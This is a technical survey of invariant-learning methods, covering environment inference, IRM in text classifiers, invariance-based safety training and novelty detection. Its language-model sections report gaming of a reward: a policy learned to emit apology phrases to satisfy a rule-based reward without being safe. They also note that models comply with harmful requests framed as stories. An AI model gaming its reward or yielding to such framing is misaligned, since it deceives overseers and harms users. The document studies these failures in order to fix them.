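Researchers usually score models on Waterbirds by worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. ERM scored 60.3%. EIIL, with worst-environment training as its last step, scored 78.7%, and the same training with the true groups scored 84.6%. EIIL did better here when Creager and colleagues stopped training the reference model early. They suspect this helps because networks learn easy background features first.

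### Two networks that relabel each other's mistakes

It is hard to know when to stop training the reference model. According to Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, earlier methods of this kind could reach 79% on Waterbirds if training stopped at the right moment, and 68% otherwise. Researchers usually find that moment with validation data that people have labelled by group, but inferring the groups is meant to make such labels unnecessary. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) lists four methods that still rely on such data. In Pezeshki and colleagues' comparison, EIIL's score on Waterbirds fell from 78.7% to 64.5% without group labels in the validation data.

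Their own method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), needs no group labels:

1. Divide the training data at random into two halves and train one network on each.
2. During training, let each network also predict the labels of the half it does not train on. It cannot have memorised these examples, so a confident mistake suggests that it is following a shortcut.
3. Replace the label of such an example with the mistaken prediction, with a probability that rises with the network's confidence. The other network now trains on the wrong label.
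4. At the end, put every example whose original label either network gets wrong in one environment, and the rest in the other.

If the network gives its predicted class a probability of $p$ and there are $n$ classes, the probability of relabelling is

$$\frac{n}{n-1}\Big(p - \frac{1}{n}\Big)$$

For two classes this is $2p - 1$, so a prediction at 50% never changes a label and one at 85% changes it 70% of the time. Suppose both networks start by following colour in Coloured MNIST with 85% confidence. One round of relabelling would reduce the proportion of labels that contradict colour from 15% to 4.5%. Colour would then predict the labels better, so the networks would become more confident in it and relabel a larger share of the remaining examples. The relabelling is meant to make the networks worse classifiers, so that their predictions follow the shortcut more closely. Pezeshki and colleagues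 choose settings such as the learning rate by taking the pair of networks that changed the most labels.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, in per cent, after worst-environment training with three sources of groups. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities.

| Dataset | Class labels only | Human environment labels | XRM environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
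| Coloured MNIST | 9.9 | 10.1 | 69.7 |
| Average of all seven datasets | 61.6 | 70.1 | 78.1 |
| Average without Coloured MNIST | 70.3 | 80.1 | 79.5 |

XRM's higher average comes entirely from Coloured MNIST, where worst-environment training fails with the original environments. On the other six datasets, XRM roughly matched the results obtained with human labels, without using them. On four of these six, XRM averaged 80.4%. Pezeshki and colleagues name a method with 58.9% as the next best without group labels, but their table lists another such method, BAM, at 79.8%.

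The gain was smaller on five DomainBed datasets. CORAL averaged 64.2% with the recorded environments and 62.8% with XRM's, while ERM averaged 61.1%. Most of the 1.4-point drop from using XRM's environments came from DomainNet, where two environments may be a poor substitute for several styles of image.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, use the same kind of held-out predictions to adjust a model's outputs during training. They argue that once a network has memorised the exceptions to a shortcut, learning a better rule no longer reduces its training loss.

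### Two worlds with the same pooled data

EIIL and XRM both rely on a guess about which feature is spurious, and pooled data cannot confirm the guess. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *ZIN* with two processes that produce identical pooled data but swap which feature is spurious. Each process has two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, a binary label $Y$, and two environments of equal size, A and B.

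- **World 1:** $X_1$ is a coin flip and $Y$ equals $X_1$ with probability 0.75. $X_2$ then copies $Y$ with probability 0.8 in A and 0.9 in B. $X_1$ is invariant and $X_2$ is spurious.
- **World 2:** $X_2$ is a coin flip and $Y$ equals $X_2$ with probability 0.85. $X_1$ then copies $Y$ with probability 0.8 in A and 0.7 in B. $X_2$ is invariant and $X_1$ is spurious.

The table gives the percentage of examples in which each feature matches the label.

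| Features that match $Y$ | World 1, A | World 1, B | World 2, A | World 2, B | Either world, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 67.5 | 68 | 59.5 | 63.75 |
| Only $X_1$ | 15 | 7.5 | 12 | 10.5 | 11.25 |
| Only $X_2$ | 20 | 22.5 | 17 | 25.5 | 21.25 |
| Neither | 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.75 |

When the environments are separate, a learner can identify which feature matches the label at a constant rate. The pooled data has the same distribution in both worlds, so an algorithm given only inputs and labels cannot distinguish them, however much data it has. If the spurious feature matches the label in only 10% of test cases, a rule that follows $X_1$ is right 75% of the time in World 1 and 10% in World 2, while a rule that follows $X_2$ is right 10% of the time in World 1 and 85% in World 2.

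This is not a peculiarity of the chosen numbers. We can write any joint distribution of a label and two features in either order:

$$P(X_1)\,P(Y|X_1)\,P(X_2|Y,X_1) = P(X_2)\,P(Y|X_2)\,P(X_1|Y,X_2)$$

The left side describes a world where $X_1$ comes first and helps produce the label, and the right side describes one where $X_2$ does. Lin and colleagues use this to construct an alternative world for any such dataset. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives a similar argument for data such as molecules, and finds that two methods that infer environments did worse than ERM.

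World 1 is Coloured MNIST, where $X_1$ is shape and $X_2$ is colour. Lin and colleagues built a version for World 2, called MCOLOR, in which colour is the invariant feature. Test accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Method | Coloured MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

In separate experiments, Pezeshki and colleagues found that XRM reached 71% on Coloured MNIST and 57% on MCOLOR, where ERM reached 85%. They also tried a second indistinguishable pair of datasets, in which shape matches the label in 85% of the pooled examples and colour in 75%. XRM scored 82% when shape was invariant and 40% when colour was. So XRM can find the right split even when the shortcut is the weaker predictor, provided the network learns the shortcut first.

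### What extra information is enough

Lin and colleagues propose to use an auxiliary variable $Z$, such as the date or place at which someone collected each example. Their method, ZIN, learns a function $\rho$ that assigns examples to $K$ environments on the basis of $Z$ alone. It solves

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ R(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[R_{\rho,k}(w \circ \Phi) - R_{\rho,k}(w_k \circ \Phi)\big]$$

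where $R_{\rho,k}$ is the risk in the $k$-th inferred environment and $w_k$ is a classifier trained for that environment. The bracket measures how much an environment would gain from having its own classifier. The assignment $\rho$ tries to make this gain large, and the representation tries to leave nothing to gain.

When the task is to select among given features, Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the invariant ones if $Z$ meets two conditions, along with some technical assumptions:

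- Once the invariant features are known, no split based on $Z$ gives further information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some split based on $Z$ changes its relation to the label.

They also show that ZIN fails if either condition is not met. In the two-world example, a date would be enough if A came before B, because splitting by date would reveal a change in $X_2$ in World 1 and in $X_1$ in World 2. The second condition resembles one that applies when environments are recorded. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* shows that too little diversity between environments makes it statistically impossible to recover the invariant features.

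The first condition excludes direct causes and effects of the label. It also excludes splits that, like EIIL's, can assign each example to any environment, because some of these splits make even the invariant feature look unstable. But an analyst cannot test this condition without knowing the invariant features, so the choice of $Z$ depends on causal knowledge.

A poor choice of $Z$ lowered ZIN's score in an experiment on satellite data, where the task was to classify land cover in Africa after training on other continents. ZIN scored 66.1% with latitude and longitude as $Z$, but 62.5% with climate variables, which themselves help to predict land cover. ERM scored 58.3% and EIIL 64.8%.

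The amount of auxiliary information also matters. In a CelebA task where gender was spuriously correlated with smiling, ZIN's worst test accuracy rose from 47.6% with one annotated attribute as $Z$, such as whether the person looks young, to 67.3% with seven. ERM scored 47.6%, and IRM with environments based on gender scored 75.0%. The number of inferred environments had little effect. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) treats that number as unknown too when it sorts recorded trajectories by environment.

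The methods therefore replace environment labels with different assumptions:

| Method | Needs besides inputs and labels | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| EIIL | A reference model | The reference model relies mostly on the spurious feature |
| XRM | Nothing | Networks learn the spurious feature first |
| ZIN | An auxiliary variable | The variable exposes every spurious feature and is uninformative about the label once the invariant features are known |
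| Stable learning | Nothing | The label given the full input does not change |

XRM's assumption is reasonable for photographs with distracting backgrounds, but it would be harmful where the simplest feature is also the right one. Using recorded environments also requires judgement, since someone has to decide what to record. Lopez-Paz, one of XRM's developers, still regards the lack of a general recipe for choosing environments as a central obstacle.

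### Invariance without class labels

Norman and Meir (2025), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning*, remove the class labels instead. Their unsupervised version of IRM looks for features whose distribution is the same in every environment:

$$P^{e}(\Phi(X)) = P^{e'}(\Phi(X))$$

It still requires environment labels, so it does not solve the problem of pooled data.

The linear method, principal invariant component analysis (PICA), shows why. It centres the data in each environment, then looks for the direction of greatest variance among those unaffected by the difference between the two covariance matrices. In one example, the data have three coordinates:

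$$X = Z_{\text{inv}}\,(1, 1, 1) + Z_e\,(1, 1, -1) + \text{noise}$$

$Z_{\text{inv}}$ has variance 1 in both environments, while $Z_e$ has variance 10 in one and 2 in the other. The solution is the direction $(1, 1, 2)$, which adds the first two coordinates to twice the third. This cancels $Z_e$ and leaves $4Z_{\text{inv}}$ plus noise. Pooled data would give only one covariance matrix, with no second one to subtract.

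For images, Norman and Meir use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a random code and learns to reconstruct the image from it. Their version, VIAE, has these parts:

- A separate environmental encoder for each training environment produces the code $Z_e$.
- One shared encoder takes the image and $Z_e$ and produces the invariant code $Z_{\text{inv}}$.
- One shared decoder reconstructs the image from both codes.

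Training pulls $Z_{\text{inv}}$ towards the same normal distribution in every environment and $Z_e$ towards a different one in each. To move an image to another environment, the user keeps its $Z_{\text{inv}}$ and draws a new $Z_e$ from that environment's distribution.

Norman and Meir tested VIAE on two sets of handwritten digits. In one set, the environments differed in the position of a white square, and in the other, the digits were red or green. They then trained linear classifiers on the codes. The table gives accuracy in per cent on new images from the training environments.

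| Prediction | White squares | Red or green | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit from $Z_{\text{inv}}$ | 84.5 | 83.2 | 10 |
| Digit from $Z_e$ | 36.2 | 34.5 | 10 |
| Environment from $Z_{\text{inv}}$ | 55.6 | 58.3 | 50 |
| Environment from $Z_e$ | 100 | 100 | 50 |

The separation is good but incomplete, since $Z_e$ retains some information about the digit. A linear classifier could also miss environment information that $Z_{\text{inv}}$ encodes nonlinearly. The task is easier than Coloured MNIST because the colours identify the environment but were not chosen to predict the digit. On CelebA, with gender as the environment, VIAE changed male faces into female ones while roughly preserving pose and expression, but Norman and Meir offer this only as a visual illustration.

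Requiring equal feature distributions also has the same drawback as feature matching in domain adaptation, since it can discard a causal variable.

A new environment has no encoder of its own, so Norman and Meir average the outputs of the existing ones. This worked reasonably well when the white square moved to a new corner, but failed for blue digits because the blue channel was always zero in training. In their 2026 conference slides, they list transfer from unknown environments without further training as an open problem.

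## Invariance in text classifiers and language models

Text classifiers also learn shortcuts, such as relying on pronouns to sort biographies by profession or on actors' names to sort film reviews. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald and colleagues tested whether IRM removes such shortcuts and whether its success depends on how the shortcut arose.

A frozen DistilBERT, a small language model with about 66 million parameters, turned each text into 768 numbers. Only a linear classifier was trained on those numbers, once with ERM and once with IRMv1.

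### Three ways to plant a shortcut

The experiments used book reviews that readers had found helpful or unhelpful, news articles on four topics, and plot descriptions of thrillers and romances. Grunenwald and colleagues gave each dataset a shortcut in three different ways:

- For a label-generated shortcut, they inserted a word that stood for the class, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of". It matched the label in 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other. They also flipped 20% of the training labels, which made the rest of the text a less reliable guide.
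- For confounding, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word misreported this variable in 1% of examples in one environment and 10% in the other.
- For selection, they inserted nothing but chose which examples to keep. Long romances and short thrillers, for instance, made up 70% of one environment and 90% of the other.

In the test data, all the shortcuts were reversed. Each cell of the table gives ERM's test accuracy in per cent, followed by IRM's.

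| Shortcut | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRM did better in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On new examples from the training environments, where the shortcut still worked, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM. Its advantage after the reversal tended to be larger when the shortcut's strength differed more between the two training environments.

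The confounding results are less reliable than the table suggests. Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty weight by accuracy on shifted test data, as in the original Coloured MNIST experiment. In those tuning runs, ERM beat IRM under confounding on all three datasets, at every level of label noise and with every weight they tried, which is hard to reconcile with the table. Under the other two mechanisms, IRM beat ERM with nearly every weight, so the choice of weight can't explain IRM's advantage there.

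### Biographies and actor names

The next experiment used the naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in a collection of 397,000 biographies. Grunenwald and colleagues trained classifiers to tell apart the two professions in each of ten pairs, such as physicians and nurses. They resampled the biographies so that 99% of the people in one training environment, and 80% in the other, had the typical gender for their profession. Everyone in the test data had the less typical gender.

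Average test accuracy was 43.35% for ERM and 78.78% for IRM, and IRM did better on every pair. The gain averaged 43.9 points for the five pairs with the most similar biographies and 26.9 points for five pairs with very different ones. A classifier is more likely to rely on gender when two professions use similar vocabulary. On the most similar pair, attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

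The correlation occurs naturally, but its strength in the experiment is artificial. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled the data, and they also flipped 25% of the training labels because the professional vocabulary would otherwise have been a much better predictor than gender. In a supplementary test with six professions, ERM still had an accuracy of 70.6% after the reversal.

For film reviews, they replaced an actor's name in 5% of the training examples. In one environment, Morgan Freeman was always paired with positive reviews and Adam Sandler with negative ones, while in the other this held 85% of the time. The table shows percentage accuracy on a mixed test set and the average loss, in percentage points, when a review contains a misleading name.

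| Method | Test accuracy | Loss from a misleading name |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9 | 18.6 |
| IRM, penalty weight 10 | 74.5 | 14.6 |
| IRM, penalty weight 100 | 70.4 | 4.9 |

A stronger penalty reduced reliance on the names but also lowered overall accuracy. With the larger weight, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 14.8 points on negative reviews but raised it by 5.1 points on positive ones. These effects partly cancel in the average drop of 4.9 points, which therefore understates the classifier's remaining reliance on names. For positive reviews, the penalty had reversed the classifier's response to the name instead of removing it.

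### Frozen features and chosen environments

Freezing the encoder makes the comparison clean, because ERM and IRM both start from exactly the same features. It also makes IRM's task easier. A linear classifier with 768 weights can't memorise tens of thousands of texts, so it avoids the perfect fit that makes the penalty vanish. The useful features also exist before training starts, as they did in the setting where IRMv1 did best on Coloured MNIST. These experiments don't cover training the language model's internal weights, which most people do to some extent when they adapt one to a task.

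Grunenwald and colleagues also had the advantage of knowing what the shortcut was, so they could build environments that differed in its strength. Someone with an ordinary collection of texts has to hope that the shortcut's strength differs between the recorded sources.

*IRM—when It Works and When It Doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) tested IRM on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The experiments moved in stages from synthetic data with a synthetic bias to natural data with a natural bias. According to Grunenwald and colleagues' summary, IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, and more when Dranker and colleagues built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

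Results are also weak when the environments are real data sources. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used an extension of DomainBed to compare ERM with 17 other methods on clinical notes and online hate speech. Each dataset combined two sources, such as two sets of clinical notes. Positive labels were about four times as common in one source as in the other during training, and this ratio was reversed in the test. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over three datasets, was 57% for ERM and 59% for IRM. The best method, at 65%, discarded training examples until source and label were no longer correlated.

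The design may explain why IRM gained so little. Since half of all labels were positive, about 20% of texts were positive in one source and 80% in the other. Suppose a phrase occurs in 75% of positive texts and 25% of negative texts in both sources. A text with this phrase then has a 43% chance of being positive in the first source and a 92% chance in the second, so the phrase is unstable by IRM's standard when the sources are the environments. But a representation that reveals the source meets the IRM constraint trivially, because no feature value then occurs in both environments. The constraint therefore excludes the useful phrase and permits the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the classes equally common in every environment.

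### One request in many forms

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a high reward more likely. The trained model's behaviour can depend on superficial wording. For example, it may refuse a harmful request in plain language but comply when the same request is presented as part of a story.

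Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, treat the different forms of a request as environments. They trained the open model Qwen-2.5-14B on harmful requests, moral dilemmas and school mathematics, with each task in several forms. A program could check the answers to some forms, such as multiple-choice questions. Another language model, whose judgement is noisy and easier to exploit, scored the answers to most open-ended forms.

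The obvious approach is to penalise the variance of the risks, as REx does. But training can also reduce the variance by making the better form worse. Suppose the risk is 0.1 on multiple-choice questions and 0.5 on open ones. The average risk plus $\lambda$ times the variance is

$$\frac{R_1 + R_2}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{(R_1 - R_2)^2}{4}$$

The objective's slope with respect to $R_1$, the multiple-choice risk, is $0.5 - 0.2\lambda$ at this point. When $\lambda$ is above 2.5, the slope is negative, so a model can lower the objective by doing worse on the multiple-choice questions.

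Wang and colleagues therefore treat the checkable form as an anchor. Their method, anchor invariance regularisation (AIR), adds the penalty

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \big(R_c - \mathrm{sg}[R_a]\big)^2$$

where $R_a$ is the risk on the anchor and sg means that training treats this value as a constant. The penalty can pull the open forms towards the anchor but can't push the anchor towards them.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, where a task counts as solved only if the model handled every form of it correctly. The new forms came from different generating models and procedures than the training forms. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that favours responses scoring above the average for their prompt.

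| Method | Safety, familiar forms | Safety, new forms | Moral, new forms | Maths, new forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.2 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 40.7 |
| GRPO with variance penalty | 35.4 | 8.8 | 3.7 | 42.5 |
| GRPO with AIR | 84.6 | 60.8 | 47.8 | 61.1 |

The variance penalty seriously hurt performance on safety and moral questions but not on maths, where a program can check most forms. This fits the explanation that unreliable scores drag down reliable ones. With a second algorithm, GSPO, AIR again produced large gains on new safety and moral forms, but the maths score fell from 54.9% to 51.3%.

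Wang and colleagues also replaced the judge for open-ended safety prompts with a rule that rewarded phrases such as "I am sorry". The model trained with GRPO alone learned to satisfy the rule, but its responses were not safe according to a stricter judge. With AIR, the model also satisfied the rule, and its responses did much better with the stricter judge.

AIR works only if the anchor is a reliable reference. If a model chooses the right option in a multiple-choice test for a bad reason, the penalty ties the open responses to that performance. It also penalises an open-ended score above the anchor's, even if the open form is simply easier. Equal average scores do not imply equal behaviour, since a model can make different mistakes in different forms.

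### Rewards that react to the wrong thing

A reward model is a network trained on people's choices between responses. It can also rely on shortcuts, and response length is a common one. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) groups responses by length and penalises differences between the groups in the distribution of the reward model's features. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a model that separates causal from non-causal features gave nearly constant average rewards across response lengths, while the scores of competing models fluctuated. As with feature matching for images, making the reward ignore length can discard useful information if longer answers to some questions really are better.

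A reward model's scores can also depend on who is asking or who the question is about. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in gender or race, and labelled each pair by whether that difference should affect the answer. A widely used kind of reward model scored identical responses higher when the prompt described a man or a white person. When Demir and colleagues trained a small Qwen model using this reward model, the responses improved overall but the differences between groups grew.

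One remedy is to penalise the gap between the average rewards for the two prompts in a pair, but scores for different prompts have no common scale. Reward models are trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every score for one prompt would not affect training. Demir and colleagues solve this problem by swapping the demographic words in the responses and scoring both sets under the same prompt.

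This version had the best ratings for open-ended responses. A simpler method, which made the model's next-word probabilities similar for both prompts, did well on tests with fixed answer choices but poorly on open-ended responses, where small early differences can grow. All four methods that Demir and colleagues tried slowed the growth of bias during training, but none prevented it.

Such pairs give a learner more information than IRM's environments do. IRM's environments contain different cows, some on grass and others on beaches, whereas a matched pair is like two photographs of the same cow, one in each place. But someone has to decide which changes should not affect the answer. For example, a person's sex is irrelevant to many questions about work but relevant to some about medicine.

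### Truth as agreement across contexts

Lopez-Paz applies invariance to statements generated by language models. *The Invariance Principle*, a book (MIT Press, June 2026), reduces the idea to one rule: "Frame your question so its answer matches across situations." Penguin Random House's description says the book covers IRM, environment discovery, language models and fairness, and presents invariance as a driver of progress in physics and other fields.

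In *Against All Likelihood* (December 2026), Lopez-Paz argues that a statement's probability under a language model is the wrong test of its truth. Improbable things happen, such as lottery wins and rare diseases, and a falsehood becomes probable if the training text repeats it often enough. If one huge source kept repeating that Berlin is the capital of France, a model trained to predict text would learn to repeat it. A careful person would check other sources, such as newspapers, encyclopaedias and teachers, and reject the claim if they all contradicted it.

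The argument draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who defined an objective fact as one invariant under all admissible transformations. In special relativity, for example, the length of an object depends on the observer's motion, but the space-time interval between two events does not. Nozick accepted that nobody can list the admissible transformations in advance. Scientists revise their lists of transformations and facts together. In machine learning, choosing the environments is therefore part of the problem.

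For a language model, Lopez-Paz suggests using the context of a question as its environment. The proposed procedure is as follows:

1. Take a question and ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer.
2. Have the model answer the question from each of these perspectives, with its reasoning.
3. Give the model all the answers and ask what is invariant across them.
4. Return the common part, or decline to answer if there is none.
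5. Optionally, train the model on the question and the resulting answer.

For a set of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist.

Majority voting, often called self-consistency, samples several answers to the same prompt and returns the most common one. If the wording of a question leads the model to the same wrong answer in seven samples out of ten, voting returns it. Lopez-Paz's procedure varies the wording and the point of view, so it should discard answers that depend on either. The answer it returns need not be the most probable one in any single context.

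Lopez-Paz also hopes to avoid a weakness of IRM, which has to infer a classifier's mechanism from labels alone. If a model's stated reason for answering "waterbird" is the water in the background, its shortcut is visible. This helps only if the stated reasoning produced the answer, and Lopez-Paz acknowledges that it may not have.

A more basic weakness is that the contexts of one model are not independent sources. Comparing them can reveal the effects of framing, but not errors found throughout the training corpus. A model that has absorbed the claim about Berlin may repeat it whether it answers as a geographer, a historian or a travel agent. Lopez-Paz therefore suggests adding other models, retrieved documents or experiments. Without them, the optional training step could reinforce a shared error. The procedure is also limited to the perspectives the model can generate, and comparing too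 many of them may leave only a vacuous answer.

*Against All Likelihood* is a sketch and reports no experiments. Wang and colleagues' results give some reason for caution, because their variance penalty penalised disagreement between contexts without a trusted reference and made the model worse. This evidence is indirect, since their penalty compared average scores, while Lopez-Paz's procedure compares the content of answers.

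Lopez-Paz concedes that the evidence for IRM's superiority over ERM "was limited". The main objection to the new proposal is the scaling hypothesis, which holds that a model with enough data would see every correlation in every environment and so would not need an explicit principle of invariance. Lopez-Paz replies that the world keeps producing new environments, so some of a model's use will always fall outside its training distribution. This is a good reason to want invariance, but the same problem affects the proposed procedure, because a model that invents its own contexts can draw only on what it has already learned.

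## Novelty detection when familiar backgrounds mislead

The methods described so far do not help with inputs from unknown classes, which a novelty detector should reject. Most detectors reuse the classifier's outputs or features, so they can rely on the same spurious features.

### From a classifier to a detector

A classifier with $K$ classes gives each class a number $f_k(x)$, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. A detector computes a score from the same network and accepts the input as known if the score reaches a threshold. Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give formulas for the common scores. With signs chosen so that a higher score means more familiar, three of them are:

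- the confidence, $\max_k e^{f_k(x)} / \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$, which is the probability of the predicted class
- the energy score, $\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$
- the distance score, $-\min_k \sqrt{(r(x)-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (r(x)-\mu_k)}$

In the last formula, $r(x)$ is the vector of features just before the final classifier, $\mu_k$ is its average for class $k$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features within a class. The formula gives the Mahalanobis distance from $r(x)$ to the nearest class average.

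Two inputs can have the same confidence but different energy scores. Confidence depends only on the difference between the logits, so logits of (5, 0) and (1, −4) both give 99.3%. Their energy scores are 5.01 and 1.01, and the lower score reflects the weaker support for the second input.

Suppose a detector scores 20 photographs of known birds and five of boats. One bird scores 0.55, nine score 0.75 and ten score 0.95. The boats score 0.50, 0.60, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.99. A threshold of 0.75 accepts 19 of the 20 birds, or 95%. It also accepts two of the five boats, so the false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95) is 40%. "Positive" means accepted as known, and a lower FPR95 is better.

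The other usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random novel one. It does not depend on a threshold. The bird scores higher in 68 of the 100 pairs of a bird and a boat, so the AUROC is 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Empty scenes that look familiar

In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) tested how well novel inputs are detected when they share a background with the training images. They trained networks to tell water birds from land birds, using versions of the Waterbirds dataset in which 50%, 70% or 90% of the birds appeared on their usual background.

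They then tried two kinds of novel input. The first was scenes of water or land without birds. The second had neither birds nor the familiar backgrounds, and came from three collections, two of other scenes and one of street numbers. The table gives results for the energy score in per cent, averaged over four runs and, for the second kind, over the three collections.

| Birds on usual background | FPR95, empty scenes | AUROC, empty scenes | FPR95, unfamiliar images | AUROC, unfamiliar images |
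|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9 | 88.5 | 19.2 | 92.8 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 81.0 | 37.4 | 92.5 |
| 90% | 74.4 | 79.8 | 51.3 | 86.8 |

The empty scenes were harder to detect at every level. At 70%, the detector accepted about three quarters of them. The network labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes as water birds and 80.7% of the empty land scenes as land birds, so it was responding to the background.

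The effect of the correlation itself is less clear. For empty scenes, nearly all the deterioration occurred between 50% and 70%, and the false positive rate varied by 12 or 13 points between runs. The detector also accepted 60% of the empty scenes when the background carried no information about the label, so the spurious correlation can't be the only cause of these errors. A simpler test on digits with coloured backgrounds gives better evidence. The false positive rate for new digits in familiar colours rose from 5% with no correlation to 30% when 90% of the training digits had one of their usual colours.

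Ming and colleagues also compared types of score. The next table gives FPR95 on Waterbirds at 70% and on CelebA. In the CelebA test, the classifier detects grey hair, most grey-haired people in the training data are men, and the novel inputs are bald men. The Gram score checks whether the network's features occur together in the usual way.

| Score | Waterbirds, empty scenes | Waterbirds, unfamiliar images | CelebA, bald men |
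|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 74.7 | 47.5 | 83.7 |
| Energy | 74.2 | 37.4 | 71.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.4 | 0.8 | 78.8 |
| Gram | 58.3 | 0.7 | 81.2 |

The two feature-based scores almost solved the easier problem but helped much less with familiar backgrounds, and on CelebA the energy score beat both. Zhang and Ranganath note that these scores combined features from all the network's layers, and that tuning the combination requires some novel examples. When they used only the last layer of features, the distance score could do worse than confidence on Waterbirds.

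### An "invariant classifier" that uses the background

To explain the failures, Ming and colleagues use the Gaussian feature model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, which has stable features $z_c$ and environmental features $z_e$. They call a classifier invariant if the same weights are optimal in every training environment. This is the IRM condition, and it doesn't require the classifier to ignore $z_e$. With too few environments, there can be a weighted sum $p^\top z_e$ for which the ratio $p^\top \mu_e/\sigma_e^2$ has the same positive value, $\beta$, in every training environment. A classifier that uses both $z_c$ and this sum can then also be invariant.

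Now take a novel input whose stable features give no evidence for either label. If $\eta$ is the proportion of examples with label +1, the classifier's log-odds for that label are

$$2\beta\, p^\top z_e + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

Only the environmental features affect this value. The theorem follows by solving for them. For any probability $c$ strictly between 0 and 1, the input receives exactly that probability of label +1 if

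$$p^\top z_e = \frac{1}{2\beta}\log\frac{c(1-\eta)}{\eta(1-c)}$$

In the Gaussian example with environments A and B, the labels were equally common and the sum $z_1 + z_2$ looked stable. The log-odds from this sum are $2(z_1 + z_2)$. An input with $z_c = 0$ and a sum of 2, the average for label +1, therefore gets 98.2% confidence. A sum of 3.45, about one standard deviation above that average, gives 99.9%.

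Such inputs are not surprising, since any linear classifier becomes arbitrarily confident about sufficiently extreme inputs. They are damaging because ordinary background values are enough to produce them. Switching to the distance score would not help, because the input with a sum of 2 is closer to the centre of class +1 than 61% of that class's own examples are.

If the classifier used only $z_c$, this input would get a confidence of 50%, the lowest possible, and a detector could reject it. But this works only if the novel input is neutral between the known classes, and a horse is not neutral if the classifier relies on humps, because horses have none.

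### Detectors trained for invariance

Ming and colleagues then trained networks with IRM and similar objectives, including DANN and CDANN, and used the energy score to detect empty scenes and bald men. DANN matches the distribution of features between environments, and CDANN does so separately for each label.

| Training | FPR95, Waterbirds | AUROC, Waterbirds | AUROC, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.2 | 81.0 | 82.0 |
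| IRM | 72.4 | 81.3 | 82.7 |
| Worst-group training | 70.8 | 82.9 | 83.4 |
| REx | 73.8 | 81.3 | 81.9 |
| DANN | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.3 |
| CDANN | 72.4 | 82.1 | 82.9 |

None of these methods clearly beat ERM. The largest gain in AUROC on Waterbirds was two points, and results typically varied by four or five points between runs.

Ming and colleagues regard this as support for their theorem, but Zhang and Ranganath offer a different explanation. Each environment in this test had only one background, water in one and land in the other. A network that recognises the background can then meet the IRM constraint trivially, as in the text experiments where each source was an environment. A fairer test would use environments that contain both backgrounds and differ in how strongly background and bird are correlated.

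One remedy is to reweight the training images so that the background no longer predicts the label. An image with label $y$ and background $z$ gets the weight $p(y)/p(y|z)$. If the two kinds of bird are equally common and 70% of each are on their usual background, a water bird on water gets a weight of 0.71 and one on land gets 1.67. On Waterbirds, this raised the AUROC of the energy score from 82.1% to 86.9%. The method requires background labels, but using the outer border of each image instead worked about as well.

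The distance score needs a further step, because features can encode the background even if the classifier ignores it. Zhang and Ranganath therefore also penalise any information about the background in the features and label together. They compute this penalty on the reweighted data because on the original data it could remove useful information. If every water bird were on water, for example, features independent of the background could not distinguish the two kinds of bird. The combined method improved the distance score in most settings, but not on coloured digits or on CelebA with the strongest correlation.

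### When invariance removes the evidence of novelty

A representation can also be too selective for novelty detection. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish ducks from sparrows, and two features are available:

| Animal | Duck's bill | Wings |
|---|---|---|
| Duck (known) | yes | yes |
| Sparrow (known) | no | yes |
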